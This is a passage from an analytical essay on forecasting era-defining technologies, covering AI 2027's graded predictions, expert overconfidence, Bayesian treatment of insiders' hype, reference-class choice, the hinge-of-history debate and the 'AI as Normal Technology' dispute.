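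Other people who follow AI closely have expected too much. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland, who is a successful forecaster, and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and transform the world within a few years. It predicted that coding agents would score 85 per cent on one well-known benchmark by mid-2025, but the best published score that summer was about 75 per cent. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario's early predictions, they estimated that progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later revised that to nearer 75 per cent.

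A slower pace delays later events more. If an event is $n$ months away in the scenario and reality moves at a fraction $r$ of its pace, the event takes $n/r$ months. Something due in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would arrive in about May 2029 at 65 per cent of the pace, or November 2028 at 75 per cent. That is an error of roughly a year to a year and a half, far smaller than the errors of AI's founders. But the calculation assumes a steady ratio, and the scenario's most dramatic claims concern a later acceleration that the early grades can't test. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own work, although they had little to gain by reporting that their scenario had been too fast.

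In the mid-2020s, some well-informed people expected AI to improve faster than it did, while the typical expert on a panel expected it to improve less than it did. A survey of the most quotable forecasters would have found mainly the first group. The results also depend on what was forecast, because the panel forecasts were about particular tests, while *AI 2027* combined tests with claims about companies, governments and the speed of research.

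### Biased, or too sure?

The scored forecasts missed in both directions, so they do not support a general rule that insiders are too optimistic. Kahn and Wiener's list and the forecasts for nuclear capacity were too optimistic, while forecasts for solar power and recent AI benchmarks were mostly too cautious. In the studies by Fye and Mullins, the events that did happen came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later. Adding ten years to correct an insider's date would require evidence about that particular technology.

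There is less evidence about calibration, because so few old forecasts state a probability, but most of it suggests overconfidence. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that outcomes fall outside experts' ranges too often, and they describe many expert forecasts as seriously overconfident. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than the formulas did, although the formulas had the better record.

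The necessary correction can be large. Suppose an expert's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and her 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only half the time. A range that catches half the outcomes extends 0.67 standard deviations each way, while one that catches 90 per cent extends 1.64. She would need to make her ranges

$$\frac{1.64}{0.67} \approx 2.4$$

times as wide. If she is also biased, widening them by this much won't be enough.

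In a pilot study, Savage and colleagues tried to get experts to widen their ranges by briefing some of them on matters outside the technology itself, such as public policy, economic conditions and how society might respond. Those forecasters gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. This makes sense, since an engineer who has thought only about a battery's chemistry may not have considered a trade war. But a range can contain the actual outcome and still be too wide to be useful. A longer study would have to check whether the briefed forecasters' ranges contain the actual outcomes about as often as the forecasters claimed.

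Another approach is to ask experts about things they can observe now. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024). Experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project has to adapt them, and the researchers then estimate future costs from the record of technologies with similar ratings. They tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. This is promising, but the test was easier than forecasting an unknown future because the histories of all three technologies were already known.

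### From what works to what changes

Most of these scores measure whether a device appeared, what it cost, or how it did on a test. They are much less informative about whether a technology changed how people live, which is the most important part of a claim that a technology will define an era. The little evidence available suggests that such changes are harder to predict. In Wise's sample, predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

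Scale is also hard to foresee in business. MIT's magazine Technology Review names technologies that it expects to be breakthroughs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reports that only four of 40 such choices had passed $10 billion in sales 10 to 15 years later. The article contrasts this 10 per cent with the more than 40 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's predictions that came true. The comparison is unfair to the magazine because Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had materialised, which can happen without $10 billion in sales. A scientific instrument, for example, might transform research without selling that much.

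A technology can become more capable without having the effect that insiders predict. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was obvious that within five years these networks would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, and that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI programs did become good at many specific tasks, such as spotting signs of a stroke. But radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and decide which scans to order. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic, one of America's largest hospital groups, employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, and many of them used AI. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

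## What can past hype tell us about a new claim to define an era?

Hinton's advice about radiologists has joined a stock of failed predictions that sceptics quote whenever somebody says a new technology will change everything. They rarely spell out the argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Insiders have often announced that their technology would begin a new era.
2. They were usually wrong.
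3. Today's insiders resemble them in the ways that matter.
4. So when today's insiders announce a new era, their word deserves little weight.

Insiders have often announced new eras, but they have seldom all agreed. Strauss promised electricity too cheap to meter, while the head of an electricity company called the phrase a myth. Drexler promised molecular factories, but most scientists in the field thought it was too early to say what such machines could do. An announcement by a few prominent people is weaker evidence than agreement across a field, and if it proves wrong, it gives less reason to blame the whole field.

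Showing that insiders were usually wrong is harder, because a technology that succeeds late can look like a failure for decades. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but steam railways didn't begin to spread until about 1830. Anyone who announced an age of steam in 1720 would have looked wrong for the rest of their life.

Today's insiders probably resemble earlier ones in temperament and incentives, since optimists still choose to enter new fields and researchers still compete for money. But their technology may not resemble the earlier ones, so their claim could be right even if earlier insiders were badly wrong.

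Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a source can be wrong most of the time and still be very informative.

### Usually wrong, but worth listening to

Take 1,000 candidate technologies, with invented numbers. Twenty of them, or 2 per cent, will define an era. Insiders proclaim a new era for 90 per cent of those twenty and for 40 per cent of the other 980. That makes 18 correct proclamations and 392 mistaken ones, so the probability that a proclaimed technology will define an era is

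$$\frac{18}{18+392} \approx 4.4\%.$$

Now suppose insiders are choosier and proclaim only 5 per cent of the other 980. They still make 18 correct proclamations, but only 49 mistaken ones, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{18}{18+49} \approx 27\%.$$

In this second case, insiders are wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, but their proclamation still raises the probability that a technology will define an era about thirteenfold. A minister who ignored insiders because of their record would lose useful information.

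What matters is how much more often insiders proclaim a new era when one is coming than when it isn't. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. It is 90 ÷ 40, or 2.25, in the first case and 90 ÷ 5, or 18, in the second. To use it, we express the starting probability as odds (2 per cent is 1 to 49) and multiply:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{Bayes factor}.$$

The sceptical argument therefore works only if insiders call mediocre technologies era-defining almost as often as they do great ones, which is a stronger premise than that they were usually wrong.

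Nobody knows either rate. To estimate how often insiders proclaim a technology that really does define an era, we would need a list of such technologies and a record of what their builders said beforehand. The list is short, and some insiders missed what was coming, as Rutherford apparently did with nuclear energy, so a figure of 90 per cent could be much too high.

The rate of grand claims among technologies that came to little is even harder to find, because we would need a list that includes the ones everybody has forgotten. Inventors who promised a new civilisation are easier to trace than those who promised a slightly better valve, because they left behind magazine covers and testimony to Congress rather than just a patent. A historian who works from the surviving publicity will therefore overestimate how often failed technologies came with grand claims.

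Both rates also depend on what counts as a proclamation. Suppose each of 300 insiders has a 1 per cent chance of calling a mediocre technology the start of an era. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

Nearly every technology has at least one quotable enthusiast who says it will define an era, so one such claim is almost no evidence that it will. Agreement among most of the core researchers would be much rarer and probably more informative. For example, most respondents to Michie's 1972 poll were far more cautious than Simon and Minsky had been in print.

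### Which past technologies should we count?

Nuclear power, cold fusion, nanotechnology and cryptocurrency come up in arguments about hype because people remember them as disappointments. Promoters of steam, electricity and the internet made extravagant claims too, but people seldom call a promise hype once it has come true, so the usual list of cases mostly leaves out the successes.

Optimists also draw on past technologies. The IMF (2025) compares AI with steam, electricity and information and communications technology (ICT), and suggests that using AI fully will likewise require new ways of organising and working. It also reports that AI's contribution to productivity has so far been modest. The comparison is a reasonable account of how AI might spread, but we can't use it to judge whether AI will be as important as these technologies, because it includes only successes.

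A reference class is the set of past cases we use to estimate how a new one will turn out. The choice of cases can determine that estimate before anyone looks at the new technology.

| Reference class | How many defined an era |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power, cold fusion, nanotechnology, cryptocurrency | 0 of 4 |
| The AI booms before the two AI winters | 0 of 2 |
| The four disappointments plus steam, electricity and the internet | 3 of 7 |
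| Steam, electricity and ICT | 3 of 3 |

The share ranges from 0 to 100 per cent, and none of these figures is a usable estimate. Some of the entries are also debatable. The first row might be 1 of 4 if nuclear weapons are counted along with power stations. The early AI booms could be counted as two failures, or as the first decades of a single technology whose outcome is still unknown.

A fair reference class needs a rule that somebody could have applied before the outcomes were known, such as including every technology that a particular magazine called a breakthrough in a particular decade. We also have to decide how closely the members should resemble the new case. It seems sensible to exclude technologies that had never worked when their promoters made the claim, such as cold fusion. We might further require a wide range of uses, or customers who pay without a subsidy. Each condition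 removes some poor comparisons but leaves fewer cases, and requiring everything that is distinctive about AI would leave no past technologies to compare it with.

There may be no neutral way to choose a reference class, but a forecaster can try several and report how much the estimate changes. Someone who gets 3 per cent from one reasonable class and 40 per cent from another should give both figures, and should be suspicious of anyone who quotes only one.

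### Is this the most important time in history?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the present age. In 2011 Derek Parfit wrote, "We live during the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries will be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. William MacAskill's *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) examines a more precise claim, that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort now rather than investing it for later.

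MacAskill begins with the prior, which is the probability we should give a claim before looking at the evidence. His rule is to treat yourself as a random member of the population. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot's prior chance of being among its 100 funniest is one in 54,000. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people, which would lower the chance to one in a million trillion.

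Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A medical trial with a barely statistically significant result has a Bayes factor of around 3. MacAskill finds it hard to see why informal arguments about future technology deserve much more weight than that.

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that the minute prior comes from the way MacAskill words the claim. MacAskill assumes that humanity will survive and multiply, whereas people who call this the hinge of history usually mean that it might not. Let $N$ be the number of people to come, in millions. If we don't know $N$, the prior is the average of $1/N$ across all the possibilities, written $\mathbb{E}(1/N)$, and even a modest chance of an early end has a large effect on that average. Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the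 present 7.7 billion people are the last generation. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(1/N) \geq 0.1 \times \frac{1}{7{,}700} = \frac{1}{77{,}000},$$

which is about thirteen powers of ten higher than one in a million trillion. A Bayes factor of roughly 8,600 would now be enough to reach one in ten.

Mogensen's mathematics is right, and it shows how much a prior can depend on wording. But one in 77,000 is still a low probability, and almost all of it comes from futures in which humanity ends with us, where we rank high partly because there is hardly anyone to compare us with.

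MacAskill also argues from the historical trend. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who summoned storms, and would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. Our successors will presumably know more than we do, so we should expect them to be more influential still. Mogensen points out that this argument implies that the present is the most influential time so far. By MacAskill's rule, that should be very improbable too, because at least 100 billion people have already lived.

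MacAskill thinks the best evidence on the other side is economic growth, because the present rate can't last. Even at 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be about $10^{86}$ times its present size after 10,000 years, or $10^{19}$ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. We therefore live in an exceptional period, and if there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls within these 10,000 years. This evidence, which anybody can check, offsets most of a tiny prior probability, although it doesn't favour our century over the next few.

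MacAskill rejects a different prior proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, partly because it is highly sensitive to the reference class, the group of people we are compared with. But MacAskill's own figures also change enormously if he compares us only with people who will live in the next thousand years. If there are 100 billion of them, the prior chance of being among the top million is one in 100,000.

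The claim that AI will matter as much as electricity is much weaker than Parfit's. Only one period can be the most influential, but many technologies can define an era, as steam, electricity and computers each have in the past 250 years or so. We therefore can't use a prior of one in 100 million, or even one in 77,000, to dismiss it. MacAskill's argument does apply to a stronger view, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the first machine far more intelligent than people could determine the whole future of civilisation.

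### A low prior is different from distrust

A low prior alone is not a reason to reject what we observe. When you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it out, the chance of getting that exact order is about one in $10^{68}$, but you still believe what you see. If the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, you will suspect that nobody shuffled them, because although a shuffle is as likely to produce that order as any other, there is now another explanation.

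MacAskill uses this example to argue that the hinge claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. Bad reasoning could easily lead people to believe that they live at the decisive moment. Current events are more vivid to us than those of the distant past or the future, and people who want the world to take a danger seriously may overstate it without realising.

His example of the first error is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." The example is awkward because, although Li Si was exaggerating and stood to gain from the war, his claim to define an era was better than most. Qin completed the conquest in 221 BC, and although its dynasty collapsed within fifteen years, emperors ruled China for most of the next two thousand years.

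A low prior for a new technology and distrust of insiders call for different responses. Enough good evidence can overcome a low prior, whoever supplies it. For example, evidence with a Bayes factor of 500 should raise a probability of 2 per cent to about 91 per cent. But if insiders would say the same thing whatever they were building, their claims have a Bayes factor of 1, and the probability stays at 2 per cent however many of them make the claim.

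The announcement doesn't lower the probability below 2 per cent, either. If other evidence had already raised the probability to 60 per cent, it would stay at 60. The fact that people always make such claims is a good reason to ignore an announcement, but not a reason to expect the technology to fail.

Someone who distrusts insiders should therefore look for evidence that insiders don't control, such as sales, independent tests and changes in how other companies work. In the invented example, suppose half of the era-defining technologies have large and fast-growing sales within a few years, but only 5 per cent of the others do. Of the 410 technologies that the less choosy insiders proclaimed, about 9 era-defining ones and 20 others would pass this test. A technology that passed would therefore have a 31 per cent chance of defining an era, compared with 4.4 per cent after the proclamation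 alone and 2 per cent before it.

### Does current AI fit the pattern?

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AI continues the old pattern in a more durable form. Ordinary hype is short-lived and tends to form around a particular breakthrough or product. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so the promise is nearly impossible to check now and funding continues for longer.

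The main evidence is a series of forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something beyond it. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028. In September 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days". A month later Anthropic's Dario Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

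Some of these statements are as vague as the theory implies. "A few thousand days" could mean 2030 or the late 2030s, and Amodei's forecast could hardly be proved wrong. But Legg gave a date and a probability. Belsunces Gonçalves claims that such shifting dates often reflect funding cycles, which a list of different people's forecasts can't show. Comparing one person's predictions before and after they raised money would be a better test.

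Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that visible progress, such as the success of ChatGPT, makes a fiction more credible. This may be true, but we would see the same progress if the promises were sound, so the progress doesn't help us decide whether they are.

AI companies already have paying customers, although the paper claims that AGI has no clear business model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the group behind *AI 2027*, the amount users are willing to pay is growing unusually fast by historical standards. Cold fusion never had a paying customer, and few people use bitcoin for everyday purchases. Still, AI customers are paying for today's models, and revenue isn't profit. Video games bring in well over $100 billion a year but haven't reorganised the economy. Fast-growing revenue makes it very unlikely that AI will prove useless,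 but it is weaker evidence that AI will define an era.

People often treat the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as the leading sceptics about AI. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they reject the label and point out that their 2025 essay of the same name compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. So they accept that AI could define an era in the usual sense. They dispute the speed, and the idea that AI is an exception to the way powerful technologies spread. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that a technology able to automate larger and larger parts of people's jobs is hardly "normal".

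In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society will change slowly even if AI improves quickly. Companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big improvements came decades later, when owners rearranged their factories around many small motors.

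Narayanan also cites a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still can't do the whole of any job that existed in 2022.

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project doubts that hours of use measure a technology's importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It argues that the most aggressive users will determine the pace, whatever cautious hospitals and courts decide. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. This is good evidence that AI spreads easily, though such a survey counts a doctor who consults it once a month the same as one who uses it for every patient.

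The group's main argument hardly depends on ordinary customers. It expects AI companies to use AI to speed up their own research, producing better AI that speeds up research further. It thinks this loop will begin within two to ten years of 2025, and that few regulations or reluctant buyers stand in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the software, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to such a loop.

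Some of the group's evidence for the loop comes from AI companies. It quotes Altman, who said that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be its use in speeding up AI research. But Altman runs a company that sells AI, so his remark shouldn't persuade anyone who already distrusts insiders until someone outside the company has measured the speedup.

Both sides also question each other's motives. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which turns the sceptics' own argument against them. If that suggestion is right, the essay's popularity is poor evidence for its thesis, but the thesis could still be correct.

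A more serious difficulty is that the thesis is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's opinion of it, and they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. They have good reason to decline, since they think the outcome depends on choices that people haven't yet made. But critics similarly complain that the promoters of AGI make claims that are hard to test.

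Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects that there is no particular reason to think evolution made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are comparing AI with trained teams who use computers, not with people working without them. Having such teams and AI systems forecast the same elections would test the forecasting prediction.
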